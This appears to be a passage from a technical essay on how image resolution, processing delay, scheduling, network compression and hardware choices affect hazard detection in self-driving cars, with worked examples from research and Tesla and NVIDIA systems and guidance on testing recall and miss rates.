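A network trained at one size can work poorly at another because the typical values of its features change. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature channel:

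y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, which the network stores during training, and γ and β are learned numbers. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for full-size images, but a mean of 3 for smaller ones. A value of 3 is then ordinary in a small image. With the full-size statistics, (x − μ)/σ is 1 instead of 0, so later layers receive a signal that the feature is unusually strong.

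Weng and Yun store a separate set of these four numbers for each input size and share all the other weights, so the car needs only one network in memory. Because the original training images were not public, Weng and Yun fine-tuned the model on 50,000 frames from another dataset and trained it to imitate the original model's full-size outputs. They did not change the layers that turn features into driving commands.

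The shared model drove about as well as two models that Weng and Yun fine-tuned separately, one for each image size. The separate statistics therefore save memory but do not improve driving at a given size.

### How delay affected the car

All the driving took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, on two routes in each of two towns. Weng and Yun ran each configuration 12 times, once per route at each of three traffic levels. To imitate a slower computer, they delayed each new command by a set time while the car continued with the previous one.

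With delays of up to 100 ms, every version of the model completed at least 11 of its 12 runs and collided in at most three. At 200 ms, no version completed more than one run, and each collided in at least ten. This happened at both input sizes, so the extra detail in full-size images did not make up for the delay.

The sudden change resembles the delay limit in the simple steering model described earlier. For delays of 100 ms and above, however, Weng and Yun also made the interval between commands equal to the delay, so at 200 ms the car received only five commands a second.

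### Switching near traffic lights

In the switching test, the car used images at 0.75 scale by default. It switched to full-size images within 5 m of a traffic light and switched back once it was more than 15 m away. The assumed delay was short for the smaller images and longer for the full-size ones.

| Assumed delays | Input | Runs completed | Runs with a collision | Lane crossings per run | Red-light violations in total |
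|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 100 ms | Always 0.75 | 12 of 12 | 2 | 6.7 | 42 |
| 50 and 100 ms | Switching | 12 of 12 | 0 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 50 and 100 ms | Always full size | 11 of 12 | 1 | 9.8 | 14 |
| 100 and 150 ms | Always 0.75 | 12 of 12 | 3 | 11.3 | 43 |
| 100 and 150 ms | Switching | 12 of 12 | 0 | 10.8 | 17 |
| 100 and 150 ms | Always full size | 11 of 12 | 7 | 66.5 | 18 |

Compared with always using the smaller image, switching cut red-light violations by more than half under both sets of delays. Always using the full-size image did about as well on red lights, so the argument for switching instead depends on collisions and lane keeping. That argument is strong with the longer delays, where the full-size model collided in seven runs and the switching model in none. With the shorter delays, they differed by only one collision, which could be chance. A model with a true collision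 rate of 22% would still complete 12 runs without a collision about one time in 20.

The switching model still ran more than one red light per run, so the test compares models that all drive poorly. The delays were also assumed rather than measured on a car's computer. They are plausible, because a 0.75-scale image has 56% as many pixels as the full-size image, so a running time of 100 ms would fall to about 56 ms if it were proportional to the number of pixels.

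The largest obstacle to using this result on the road is the trigger for changing resolution. The software got the exact position of each light from the simulator. Weng and Yun suggest using a map instead, but this would bring the failures described for map-guided crops, such as missing temporary lights. A car also has to switch much farther than 5 m from the light. With a 0.1 s delay and braking at 6 m/s², it can stop within 5 m only at speeds up to about 26 km/h. At 54 km/h (15 m/s), with a 0.5 s delay and gentle braking, it needs 45 m.

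Weng and Yun argue that a car can often use coarser images between junctions, where speeds are usually higher and the car travels farther during each millisecond of delay. This makes sense for lane keeping, but a faster car also has to detect hazards farther ahead. The 60° example camera needs a scale factor of at least 0.64 to put 20 pixels on a pedestrian at the dry stopping distance for 30 m/s. At 15 m/s, 0.19 is enough. A switching system could use these values as the minimum scale factor for each speed, but the larger images would mean longer delays on fast roads.

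### Letting urgent regions go first

Resizing a whole frame scales a parked car and a child in the road by the same factor. In *On Removing Algorithmic Priority Inversion from Mission-critical Machine Inference Pipelines* (2020), Liu, Yao and colleagues called the resulting problem priority inversion, in which urgent work has to wait for less urgent work.

Suppose the software cuts five regions out of the image, each of which takes 20 ms to process. The first four contain parked cars and the fifth contains a child. If the GPU processes the regions in order of arrival, the result for the child is ready after 100 ms. If it processes the child's region first, the result is ready after 20 ms. A car at 10 m/s travels 0.8 m in the 80 ms saved.

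Liu and colleagues use lidar to locate objects and cut a region around each one from the camera image. The deadline for each region is the object's time to collision. If a newer image of the same object arrives before the GPU has processed the old one, the software discards the old one. The GPU then processes regions of the same size in groups.

Reordering the queue doesn't help if the GPU has just started a long task. *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most accelerators lack the circuits needed to interrupt a task. Liu and colleagues therefore divided their network into stages, each with its own output. The mandatory first stage gives a rough answer, which the later stages improve. An urgent region waits only for the current stage to finish, and the software can return to the interrupted region later.

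On an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a full 1920 × 1280 frame took 350 ms on average. Processing only the regions took 105 ms, and removing duplicates reduced this to 83 ms. Even then, many frames took longer than the 100 ms between images, so the order of processing still mattered.

Removing duplicates carries a small risk of discarding a different object. When the software treated two regions as duplicates only if their overlap score was at least 0.9, it removed 35% of them, and one in 2,000 removals was wrong. At a threshold of 0.7, it removed 67%, and one in 200 removals was wrong.

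In most frames, objects had similar deadlines, so processing them in order of arrival worked about as well as always finishing the most urgent object first. But *Taming Algorithmic Priority Inversion in Mission-Critical Perception Pipelines* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that for objects less than a second from a collision when they first appeared, processing in order of arrival missed many more deadlines than methods that put urgent objects first. An average over all objects can therefore hide the cases in which a car needs to prioritize urgent objects.

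In these tests the lidar had already found the objects and the network only had to classify them, so the results don't show how many hazards the whole system would miss. Liu and colleagues also assume that a separate emergency system, which could use simple distance sensors and no AI, can override the planner and prevent a collision.

### Following objects without lidar

In *Self-Cueing Real-Time Attention Scheduling in Criticality-Aware Visual Machine Perception*, Liu, Fu and colleagues describe a later scheduler that uses only the camera. It runs the detector on a full frame every one or two seconds. In between, it tracks the detected objects with optical flow, a fast method that estimates how far each pixel has moved since the previous image, and then runs the detector on selected regions.

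The software moves each box by the median movement of the pixels inside it. It also keeps a larger search region, because this estimate may be wrong. If a box extends from pixel 100 to 140, and the pixels in it move between 2 and 6 pixels to the right in each frame, the search region extends from 102 to 146 after one frame. After three, it extends from 106 to 158 and is 52 pixels wide instead of 40. The region keeps growing until the detector finds the object again.

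Liu and colleagues chose optical flow over a Kalman filter because the filter needs several observations to estimate an object's path and may fail when the object swerves. However, optical flow produces a larger area to process when the pixels in a region move differently from one another, for example when the region includes some background.

### Packing regions onto a canvas

Processing many small regions one at a time wastes computing time, because each run of the detector has a fixed overhead. In *Algorithms for Canvas-Based Attention Scheduling with Resizing*, Hu, Gokarn and colleagues (2024) instead place several regions on one small image, called a canvas. The detector processes the whole canvas in a single run, and the software moves the resulting boxes back to their positions in the camera image.

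Earlier canvas methods used a fixed canvas size and assumed that the camera stood still. Sakib, Hu and Abdelzaher (2025), in *CSRAP*, adapted the idea to a moving car and let the software choose the size and number of canvases. Their method gives each object i an uncertainty score:

U_i(t) = w_i (t − t_i) / A(r).

Here t − t_i is the time since the detector last began to examine the object. A(r) is the accuracy that the researchers measured in advance for objects of that size after shrinking them by a factor r. The weight w_i is the object's importance multiplied by

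u_i = √(search region area / original box area) / t_full,

where t_full is the time a full-frame pass takes. An object whose search region grows quickly therefore gets a higher weight. The scheduler tries to make the highest score among all the objects as low as possible.

Suppose an object has an importance of 1 and its search region has 1.44 times the area of its box. A full-frame pass takes 0.419 s, so the weight is 1.2/0.419, or 2.9 per second. After 0.2 s, the score is 0.64 if the accuracy is 0.9, and 0.95 if shrinking the region has lowered the accuracy to 0.6. To keep the score from exceeding 0.64 in the second case, the detector would have to process the region every 0.13 s.

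Sakib and colleagues illustrate the choice of canvas with seven objects. A nearby pedestrian covers 128 × 128 pixels, two vehicles 96 × 96 each, two bicycles 64 × 64 each and two distant signs 48 × 48 each. The detector processes the first of every four frames in full. For the other three frames, the computer has time for one of these options:

| Canvas size | Canvases in three frames | Effect |
|---|---|---|
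| 128 × 128 | 3 | Frequent looks, but the pedestrian has to shrink to about 0.3 of its width |
| 256 × 256 | 2 | Less frequent looks with little or no shrinking |
| 512 × 512 | 1 | One look, with every object at full resolution |

The middle option looks best in this example. The seven regions total 47,616 pixels, and a 256 × 256 canvas has 65,536. With careful placement, all seven fit at full resolution. A fast packing method may guarantee a fit only when the regions fill no more than half the canvas. To meet that limit, they would have to shrink to 83% of their original width.

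CSRAP's scheduler assigns the objects to canvases and then enlarges them step by step, each time choosing the enlargement with the largest weighted gain in accuracy per added pixel. It usually enlarges small objects first, because shrinking reduces their detection accuracy the most. The scheduler works this way because finding the best arrangement for every frame would take too long.

### CSRAP on a small computer

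Sakib and colleagues tested CSRAP on a Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power computer with 8 GB of memory. They used front-camera videos from the Waymo Open Dataset, at 1920 × 1280 pixels, and a large YOLOv11 detector that they had not retrained on driving images. Processing a full frame took 419 ms. CSRAP averaged 78.3 ms per frame, including 59.1 ms for the detector and about 12 ms for scheduling.

CSRAP achieved higher recall and AP than five other schedulers, in both ordinary and busy traffic. Three of the others had slightly higher precision because they processed fewer frames without shrinking anything. CSRAP also had the highest recall for objects within 30 m. When the researchers randomly removed up to 60% of the frames, its AP stayed close to that of a detector that processed every remaining frame in full.

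Part of CSRAP's advantage came from the computer used, an Orin Nano. Two of the other schedulers process equal-sized regions in groups, and they took 104 and 108 ms per frame. On the Orin Nano, the time for a group grew almost in proportion to the number of regions, even at 256 × 256 pixels, so grouping saved little time. Liu and colleagues had found that grouping small regions reduced the time per region on the more powerful Xavier. An engineer should therefore measure the effect of grouping on the car's own chip before choosing between canvases and groups.

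The results provide little evidence about distant hazards. Sakib and colleagues used the width of an object's box to estimate how close it was, and counted the object as critical only if the box was wide enough for its class. In the 60° example camera, a pedestrian 0.5 m wide is only 9 pixels wide at 90 m. A scheduler that gives narrow boxes lower priority may rarely examine that pedestrian, even though a car at 30 m/s already has to brake.

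The average time also hides how long each full-frame pass takes. With ten frames between passes and 100 ms between images, a 419 ms pass takes up 42% of the time. At 70 ms between images, it takes up 60%. If the detector can't stop partway through, an urgent region may have to wait for the whole pass, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 12.6 m. Dividing the network into stages would shorten this wait, but storing intermediate results takes extra memory, and the early outputs are less accurate.

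### When the urgency estimate is wrong

A scheduler can give a dangerous object too little processing if its estimate of the object's distance, speed or importance is wrong. A child standing at the kerb has no defined time to collision until they step into the road, so a scheduler that sets priority only by current movement would rank the child below a slower car ahead in the vehicle's own lane.

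One safeguard is to assume the most dangerous plausible values. If an object is an estimated 60 m away, give or take 15 m, and the car is closing at 15 m/s, the software can assume a distance of 45 m and plan for a collision in 3 s instead of 4 s. More objects then count as urgent, and in heavy traffic the "urgent" label may no longer help distinguish between them.

Another safeguard is to inspect every object at a minimum rate. CSRAP's score partly ensures this, because it rises until the detector examines the object again. But an object with a tenth of the weight takes ten times as long to reach the same score, so CSRAP's scheduler also has a setting for the minimum number of inspections. Examining 20 unimportant regions of 64 × 64 pixels in every frame would take 81,920 pixels, more than a whole 256 × 256 canvas, but examining each one every fifth frame would take a quarter of the canvas.

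### When something new appears between full passes

A camera-only scheduler can follow only the objects it has already found. If a child runs out just after the camera takes the image for a full-frame pass, the detector may not process that part of the scene again until the next pass. With a pass every second and a processing time of 0.42 s, the first detection can come 1.42 s after the child appears. A car at 10 m/s travels 14 m in that time, so it would reach the child in the earlier example, who ran out 13.5 m ahead, before the software detected the child.

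Running full passes more often shortens the wait for the next one but leaves less computing time for other work. Sakib and colleagues tested intervals of 5 to 25 frames between full passes and found the highest recall near 10. At an interval of 5 frames, the full passes alone would take up 84% of the Orin Nano's computing time.

Checking a shrunken copy of every frame protects better against hazards close to the car, which are large enough to detect even after shrinking. A copy a third as wide and a third as high has a ninth of the pixels. If the running time fell in proportion, the detector would need about 47 ms for each copy, nearly half the time between frames, which would leave less time to detect distant objects.

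Lidar or radar can also reveal new objects between passes. Liu and colleagues avoided lidar because it is expensive, has limited range, and needs software to keep it precisely aligned and synchronised with the camera.

### When the size keeps changing

Suppose a detector can find a distant pedestrian in a full-size image, but processing the image takes too long. The scheduler shrinks the next image, and the detector misses the pedestrian, but the smaller image frees enough time to return to full size. If the detector finds the pedestrian with a probability of 0.9 at full size and 0.2 at the smaller size, it finds the pedestrian in all of three successive frames 73% of the time at full size, but at most 16% of the time when the sizes alternate. A system that requires three detections in a row before braking would therefore brake much later with alternating sizes.

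Weng and Yun's two distances prevent rapid switching near a light because the car switches to full-size images within 5 m of it but switches back only when more than 15 m away. The longer delay of full-size images therefore lasts for an extra 10 m after the light, or 1 s at 10 m/s. A scheduler without a map can instead hold each size for a minimum number of frames, but it should always be able to increase the size immediately.

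An image can also stay too small. RTScale predicts sensitivity from the image it has just processed, so a pedestrian who disappears at the smallest size can't raise the prediction. Processing each camera's image at full size at regular intervals would prevent this. In the three-camera example, enlarging the right image to full size takes another 8 ms. To meet the deadline, the scheduler would shrink the left image to 512 pixels wide and the front image to 768 for that interval.

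The rest of the driving software also has to handle each change in image size, because confidence thresholds and the age of the results differ between sizes. At 10 m/s, if the delay rises from 50 to 100 ms, the car travels another half metre before the result arrives. Attaching the capture time to every result lets the planner correct for the car's movement. The computer must also have the network ready for every permitted size. In RTScale, five prepared sizes and the added network increased memory use by at most 2.1%.

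### When processing takes longer than planned

RTScale can guarantee that it meets its deadline only if the longest processing time at each image size is known. In the example, the three images take exactly 60 ms, so any delay makes the last result late. RTScale makes late results more likely because it uses spare time to process images at larger sizes. Every image can take longer than expected if other programs compete for memory or the chip slows down when hot.

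Reserving 10% of the deadline would leave 54 ms. The scheduler would then shrink both side images to 512 pixels wide and the front image to 896, and the expected F1 for the front camera would fall by about 10%. The reserve would cover overruns of up to 6 ms.

Zou and colleagues distinguish soft deadlines, which a system may occasionally miss, from hard deadlines, which require a proven limit on the response time. When many tasks share an accelerator, engineers often have to assume delays much longer than usual to prove that limit. They then have to choose smaller images or a faster chip, and much of the chip's capacity goes unused in normal driving.

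A car can also limit the harm from a late result. The scheduler can process the most important image first, so an overrun delays the least important one. A network with several stages can return a rough answer on time, or the software can reuse the last boxes and forecast where the objects have moved. These last two methods give the car results that are timely but less accurate, and forecasts leave out new hazards.

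If even the smallest images would take too long, RTScale's scheduler returns an error, and other software has to decide what the car does next. That software could slow the car down. Reducing the speed from 30 to 15 m/s cuts the dry stopping distance from 90 to 26 m, so the detector can find the same pedestrian with far fewer pixels. But the car has to slow down gradually to avoid being hit from behind, and it still needs usable results until it reaches the lower speed.

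## Shrinking the network or replacing the computer

An engineer can also leave the image at full size and reduce the time needed to process each pixel. A convolutional network needs about four times as many multiplications for a full-size image as for one with half the width and height, so it would have to run about four times faster to finish in the same time.

### Lower-precision arithmetic

Engineers usually train networks with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Quantization converts these to shorter ones, often 8-bit integers, which take a half or a quarter of the memory and bandwidth. Many chips also multiply them faster. The software divides each value x by a step size s and rounds the result:

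q = round(x/s), with s = largest absolute value / 127.

A few large values make the step too coarse for all the others. Suppose a layer combines position information, with values up to 127, and image features, with values up to 4. With a shared step of 1, a weak feature of 0.4 rounds to zero. If the features have their own step of 4/127, 0.4 rounds to 0.41.

Yu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Q-PETR*, found this kind of mismatch in a family of detectors that use several cameras to place boxes in three dimensions. Ordinary 8-bit conversion lowered average precision on the nuScenes driving data by up to 58.2%. After the researchers redesigned how the network represents positions, the loss was less than 1%.

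Another solution is to use more bits only in the steps that need them. *FALCON* (2026) describes a network on a reprogrammable chip that marks which parts of the space around a car are occupied. Most of the network uses 8-bit numbers, but the step that moves image features into an overhead view uses 16-bit numbers. With 8 bits there too, the average overlap between predicted and true areas would have fallen from 31.4 to 22.0. Even at 8 bits, extracting features from six 704 × 256 images, one after another, took about 273 ms.

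Rounding a network's numbers to integers may reduce detection accuracy most for small objects. In *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026), converting detectors to integer arithmetic lowered average precision on aerial images, with the largest drop for small objects. Retraining with simulated rounding recovered much of the overall loss, but less of the loss for small objects. Aerial images differ from road scenes, so an engineer would need to repeat the comparison on distant pedestrians and traffic lights.

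### Pruning

Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to matter least. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, applied it to Alpamayo 1.5, an update of NVIDIA's open driving model. They estimated how much removing each unit would increase the model's error in writing its reasoning and in planning a path, and ranked the units separately for each task. The two rankings often differed in the later layers, so their method, MoOP, keeps any unit that ranks high on either.

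The table compares MoOP with Týr-the-Pruner, an existing method for language models. The path error is the average distance between the path a driver took and the closest of six predicted paths. The simulator score rises with progress along the route and falls if the car leaves the road or causes a collision. The last column gives the share of questions about driving videos that the model answered acceptably.

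| Model | Parameters removed | Path error | Simulator score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.84 m | 0.750 | 73.2% |
| MoOP | 24% | 0.95 m | 0.828 | 68.8% |
| Týr-the-Pruner | 24% | 0.95 m | 0.786 | 34.2% |
| MoOP | 30% | 1.24 m | 0.866 | 47.4% |
| Týr-the-Pruner | 30% | 2.05 m | 0.742 | 6.2% |

A model that always answered "yes" would score 37.6% on the questions. Týr-the-Pruner did no better at 24%, yet its simulator score was slightly higher than the original model's. In one scene, it and two other pruned models answered that there was no traffic light, while the MoOP version correctly reported a green one. A pruned model may still respond to a traffic light that it can't describe in words, so these answers don't prove that it would run a red light. However, a good average driving score isn't enough to show that pruning left the model's understanding of the scene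 intact.

Kim and colleagues also pruned the part of the model that generates the path, bringing the total reduction to 39.4%. The model's running time fell from 1,342 to 978 ms and its peak memory from 22.5 to 14.3 GiB. The pruned model is 1.37 times as fast as the original, far short of the fourfold speedup needed to replace half-size images.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student has fewer weights, so it runs faster. But it can copy only what it can work out from its own input. If training minimises the squared difference between their outputs, the student's best output for an image x is

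student(x) = E[teacher's output | x],

which is the teacher's average output over all the scenes that look like x to the student. Suppose the teacher receives full-size images and brakes at 6 m/s² for debris, which is only a faint smudge in the student's smaller image. If one in ten scenes with such a smudge contains debris, the student learns to brake at 0.6 m/s², which is too little to stop in time.

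Training a model to imitate the original model's outputs on full-size images does not always make up for a smaller input. Weng and Yun trained their model this way, but it ran more than twice as many red lights with images at 0.75 scale as with full-size ones.

### Fewer frames or a faster chip

Processing a quarter as many images saves about as much computing as halving each image's width and height. Suppose a car has to detect a pedestrian in three images before it brakes. In the worst case, the third image arrives after 150 ms at 20 images a second and after 600 ms at 5 images a second. A car at 30 m/s travels 13.5 m in the extra 450 ms, and another 2.5 m while the detector processes the larger image. Halving the width and height instead would shorten the detection range by 70 m under the 20-pixel rule.

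For a hazard visible from far away, dropping frames therefore does much less harm than dropping pixels. When a child runs out close to the car, dropping frames is the worse choice, because the first image of the child can arrive 150 ms later at 5 images a second than at 20. A car at 10 m/s travels 1.5 m in that time, and the car in the earlier example stopped only 0.2 m short of the child.

Xiao and colleagues' text-reading test is the closest recent comparison on driving video. For the same number of pixels, their system read almost four times as much text from full-size frames as from a larger number of shrunken ones. But text on signs stays still, and a low frame rate does more harm when objects move, as in Yang and colleagues' test with skipped frames.

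A faster chip shortens the delay without removing pixels, frames or weights, but it can't recover detail that the camera didn't record. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the same detector's streaming AP was 5 points higher on a desktop GPU than on a Jetson AGX Orin. Faster chips cost more, use more power and produce more heat. A new chip may also round numbers or resize images differently, so engineers have to repeat the detection tests.

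### Tesla's two computers

Two generations of Tesla cameras and computers run versions of Full Self-Driving (FSD), driving software that a driver must supervise. Tesla installed the older generation, Hardware 3 (also called AI3), from early 2019 through early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Its successor is Hardware 4, or AI4.

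The best available camera figures come from outside analysts. A sensor comparison by Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, lists 1.2 megapixels for AI3 and 5 megapixels for AI4's Sony IMX963. Singh, in *What's Coming in Tesla FSD V13*, gives a more exact figure of 5.44 megapixels for AI4, about 4.5 times as many as AI3. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that AI3 had three front cameras and AI4 had two, so the front cameras' combined pixel count only roughly tripled.

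Singh reports that Tesla trained version 12 on AI3 video and shrank the AI4 images to match. If the images kept their proportions, their width and height were scaled by about 0.47, so the networks in AI4 cars received about 22% of the pixels their cameras recorded. Halving the width and height would have left slightly more, 25%.

Version 13 ended this. Tessie's *Version 2025.26.7.10* (2025) reproduces Tesla's release notes for the Australian and New Zealand edition, which list "36 Hz, full-resolution AI4 video inputs". Singh cites a Tesla engineer who put the total input at 1.3 billion pixels a second. That is 36 million pixels per time step, almost 14 times the input of METEOR, the Autoware reference network.

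The same notes list 4.2 times as much training data, five times the training compute, network designs made for AI4, a new controller and half the delay between light reaching the camera and a control command. An improvement in version 13's driving could have come from any of these. No public comparison isolates the effect of resolution. To do that, Tesla would have to train one network design twice on the same data, at scale factors of 0.47 and 1.0, and drive with both versions on AI4 at the same frame rate.

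In April 2026, Elon Musk said that AI3 cars "simply do not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". Electrek (2026) reports that he blamed AI3's memory bandwidth, which is an eighth of AI4's. Shrinking the image does little to overcome this limit if the network is large, because the chip has to read the same weights whatever the image size. If AI4 could read a network's weights in 20 ms, AI3 would need 160 ms, almost six times the interval between frames at 36 Hz. The upgrade Musk described replaces the cameras as well as the computer.

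Tesla began releasing version 14 Lite for AI3 in June 2026. Musk had called it a "distilled" version of the AI4 software. 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes engineers compressing the main model while trying to keep its driving decisions. The report puts AI3's memory bandwidth at about 15% of AI4's, slightly above Musk's figure. If the smaller model is trained to copy a teacher model that receives AI4 images, it faces the limit described above, because some of the teacher's decisions depend on detail that AI3 cameras don't record.

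Owners soon reported overheating. Lambert (2026), in *Watch Tesla FSD v14 Lite drive over a giant log without stopping*, describes faults above 90 °C, forced disengagements and a few computers that needed replacing. The article is mainly about a video that one owner posted in August. In it, a car running version 14.1 Lite travels at 32 mph on a wet, foggy road and drives over a log without braking.

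This is one owner's account, and it doesn't show that low resolution was the cause. On a wet road, with the braking and delay assumed earlier, a car at that speed needs about 41 m to stop. If the camera had a 60° view and the log was 0.3 m high, the log would have covered about 8 rows of a 1,280-pixel-wide image at that distance. Pinggera and colleagues' stereo method detected debris about 6 pixels high, though in clearer conditions. Fog may have hidden the log, or the network may have detected it but planned badly. Nobody has reported how an AI4 car responded to the same log.

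Tesla has since given AI3 owners no date for an upgrade. In July, Musk pointed to newer computers still in development instead of AI4, according to the Turkish news report *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (Haberler, 2026). Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla passed over a question about the upgrade on the October earnings call. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars with version 15, around the second quarter of 2027. According to the September report on version 14 Lite, AI3 cars will not be able to run version 15.

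### The limit on image tokens

Driving models that reason in words are vision-language models, which convert each image into tokens, lists of numbers that the language network processes in the same sequence as words. More tokens take more time and memory, so designers have to limit how many each image produces, and shrinking the image is one way to do this.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the design behind its Alpamayo models, uses one token for each 28 × 28 block of pixels:

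tokens per image = (W/28) × (H/28).

A 448 × 280 image therefore gives 160 tokens. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the 2026 version takes four frames from each of four cameras and shrinks them from 1920 × 1080 to 576 × 320, a scale factor of 0.3. By the same formula, the 16 images produce about 3,800 tokens, compared with about 42,000 at full size.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, the original Alpamayo 1.5 took 691 ms to process its input before it began writing, about half of the total time. If processing time grew only in proportion to the number of pixels, full-size images would take 7.8 s. In the earlier Alpamayo 1, writing the reasoning took most of the time, so the benefit of fewer image tokens depends partly on how much text the model writes.

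One of Alpamayo 1.5's four default cameras has a telephoto lens, which makes up for much of the detail that downscaling loses straight ahead. If the front cameras have 30° and 120° fields of view, a 1.7 m pedestrian 90 m away is 20 pixels tall in the 576-pixel-wide telephoto image and 3 pixels tall in the wide one. Since 90 m is the dry stopping distance for 30 m/s, the telephoto view just meets the 20-pixel rule at that speed. But the pedestrian fills only about 15% of the area that one token represents in the telephoto view, and less than 1% in the wide view.

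Other designs combine the cameras before making tokens. *Alpamayo-R1* describes an option that projects features from all the cameras onto three flat grids, one seen from above and two from the sides. With grids of 96 × 96, 96 × 48 and 96 × 48 cells and one token per 8 × 8 cells, the total is

144 + 72 + 72 = 288 tokens

per time step, however many cameras there are and whatever their resolution. Seven cameras at 160 tokens each would need 1,120. *Efficient Multi-Camera Tokenization with Triplanes for End-to-End Driving* (2025) reports that this method used up to 72% fewer tokens and made inference up to 50% faster, with the same planning accuracy on recorded drives. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes Flex, which also combines frames from different times. It used 3 to 20 times fewer tokens, processed 2.2 times as many clips a second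 and improved planning.

Both papers used 20,000 hours of driving, but average planning accuracy is a poor test of whether a system still detects small hazards after compression. If losing a distant pedestrian adds 5 m to the path error in one clip out of 1,000, the average rises by only 5 mm. A better test would compare recall for distant people and traffic lights before and after compression. *Prune2Drive* (2025), which deletes tokens after the model has made them, warns that careless deletion can lose critical cues spread across the cameras. Its software learns how many tokens to delete from each camera based on how important that camera is for driving.

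NVIDIA reported a latency of 99 ms for Alpamayo-R1 in on-road tests in 2025, but newer models can be much larger. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) has 34 billion parameters and needed about 70 GiB of GPU memory with seven cameras. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page now describes the Alpamayo models as cloud-based teachers, which developers can distil into smaller models for NVIDIA's in-car computer. Alpamayo 1.5 receives 576 × 320 images, and a student model trained only to copy it would tend to miss the same hazards, even if the student's own camera images were large enough to show them.

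## Testing whether the system is good enough

The system has to detect hazards early enough for the car to stop, whatever mix of image sizes, crops and hardware an engineer chooses. Testing usually begins with recorded images, which are easy to reuse, then moves on to timing the system on the car's own chip, and then to driving.

### Recall at the required distance

An engineer should measure recall separately by distance, by height in pixels and by class. Recall by distance shows whether the car detects objects far enough away to stop. Recall by pixel height helps explain a poor result and predict how the same detector would perform behind a different lens. Recall by class keeps good results on common objects from hiding poor results on rare ones.

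Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s has to stop for pedestrians, which takes 90 m under the earlier dry-road assumptions. Its specification sets only a minimum AP of 85 at a required overlap of 0.50. The table gives invented results for 1,000 pedestrians filmed with the 60° example camera.

| Distance | Height at half size | Pedestrians | Recall, half size | Recall, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
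| Under 30 m | over 47 px | 500 | 99% | 99% |
| 30–60 m | 24–47 px | 300 | 95% | 98% |
| 60–90 m | 16–24 px | 120 | 80% | 95% |
| 90–110 m | 13–16 px | 80 | 45% | 90% |
| All | | 1,000 | 91.2% | 97.5% |

If precision stays at 98% or higher up to a recall of 91.2%, the half-size system has an AP of at least 89 and passes. But it misses 55% of the pedestrians just beyond 90 m, where the car has to start reacting. If it first detects a pedestrian at 60 m, the car is still going 68 km/h when it hits them. The average doesn't show this problem because half the pedestrians are within 30 m.

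The specification should therefore set a minimum recall for the band just beyond the required range. With only 80 pedestrians in that band, the 95% confidence interval for the half-size system's recall is about 35% to 56%, which is enough to reject the system if the minimum is 90%. The full-size system's interval is about 82% to 95%, so this test can't establish that it meets the same minimum.

### Distance at first stable detection

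The next test replays the car's whole approach to each hazard, because recall on separate images doesn't show whether detections flicker from frame to frame. It records the distance at which the system confirms the hazard and then keeps track of it. For example, confirming could require three detections in a row, and keeping track could mean that no later gap is longer than the tracking software can bridge.

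Each test run measures the distance at which the system confirms a pedestrian, and the pass mark should apply to the shortest distances, not the mean. If the system confirms nine pedestrians at 120 m and one at 50 m, the mean is 113 m, but a car travelling at 30 m/s can't stop within 50 m and hits the tenth pedestrian.

Recorded drives contain few rare hazards, such as debris or a child near the road, so engineers have to stage those scenes. They also can't use a replay to see what happens after the system acts, because the recorded car doesn't respond to the system's commands.

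### How many trials support a low miss rate

A test without a single miss doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true chance of a miss is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound rises with every miss.

| Misses | 95% upper bound | Trials to support 1% | Trials to support 0.1% |
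|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |

The engineer must choose the number of trials in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes the bound too low. A good system can also fail the test by chance. One that misses one hazard in 1,000 on average has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 300 trials.

Successive frames are not independent trials. If a pedestrian's dark coat matches the road in one frame, it will probably match in the next. At 30 m/s and 20 images a second, the car takes about 13 images while a pedestrian is between 110 and 90 m away, so 23 approaches produce 299 images. With m images per approach and a correlation ρ between misses in the same approach, n images are worth only

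n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. If ρ is 0.8, the 299 images are worth 28 trials. With no misses, the upper bound is then 11%, not 1%.

Counting each approach as one trial avoids most of this problem. But 300 approaches to the same dummy on the same evening mainly show how the system handles that dummy in that evening's conditions. To support a 1% miss rate separately for each of five kinds of hazard, by day and night and on wet and dry roads, testers need 20 groups of 300 approaches, or 6,000 in total.

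### Timing a hot, busy computer

Engineers should repeat the full-load timing test described earlier on the finished system, with the chip at its highest normal operating temperature.

Testers should record the longest run of late results as well as the slowest results. If the system discards late results and processes 20 images a second, one late result delays the next update by 50 ms. Three in a row delay it by 150 ms, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 4.5 m.

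An hour of driving produces 72,000 results, but from only one chip on one day, so the test should include several cars and hot weather. Even then, the test can't show whether the results are correct.

### Driving with the outputs in control

A closed-loop test can reveal problems that replays can't. For instance, hard braking tips the camera down, and delay can lead to collisions, as in the CARLA experiment described earlier.

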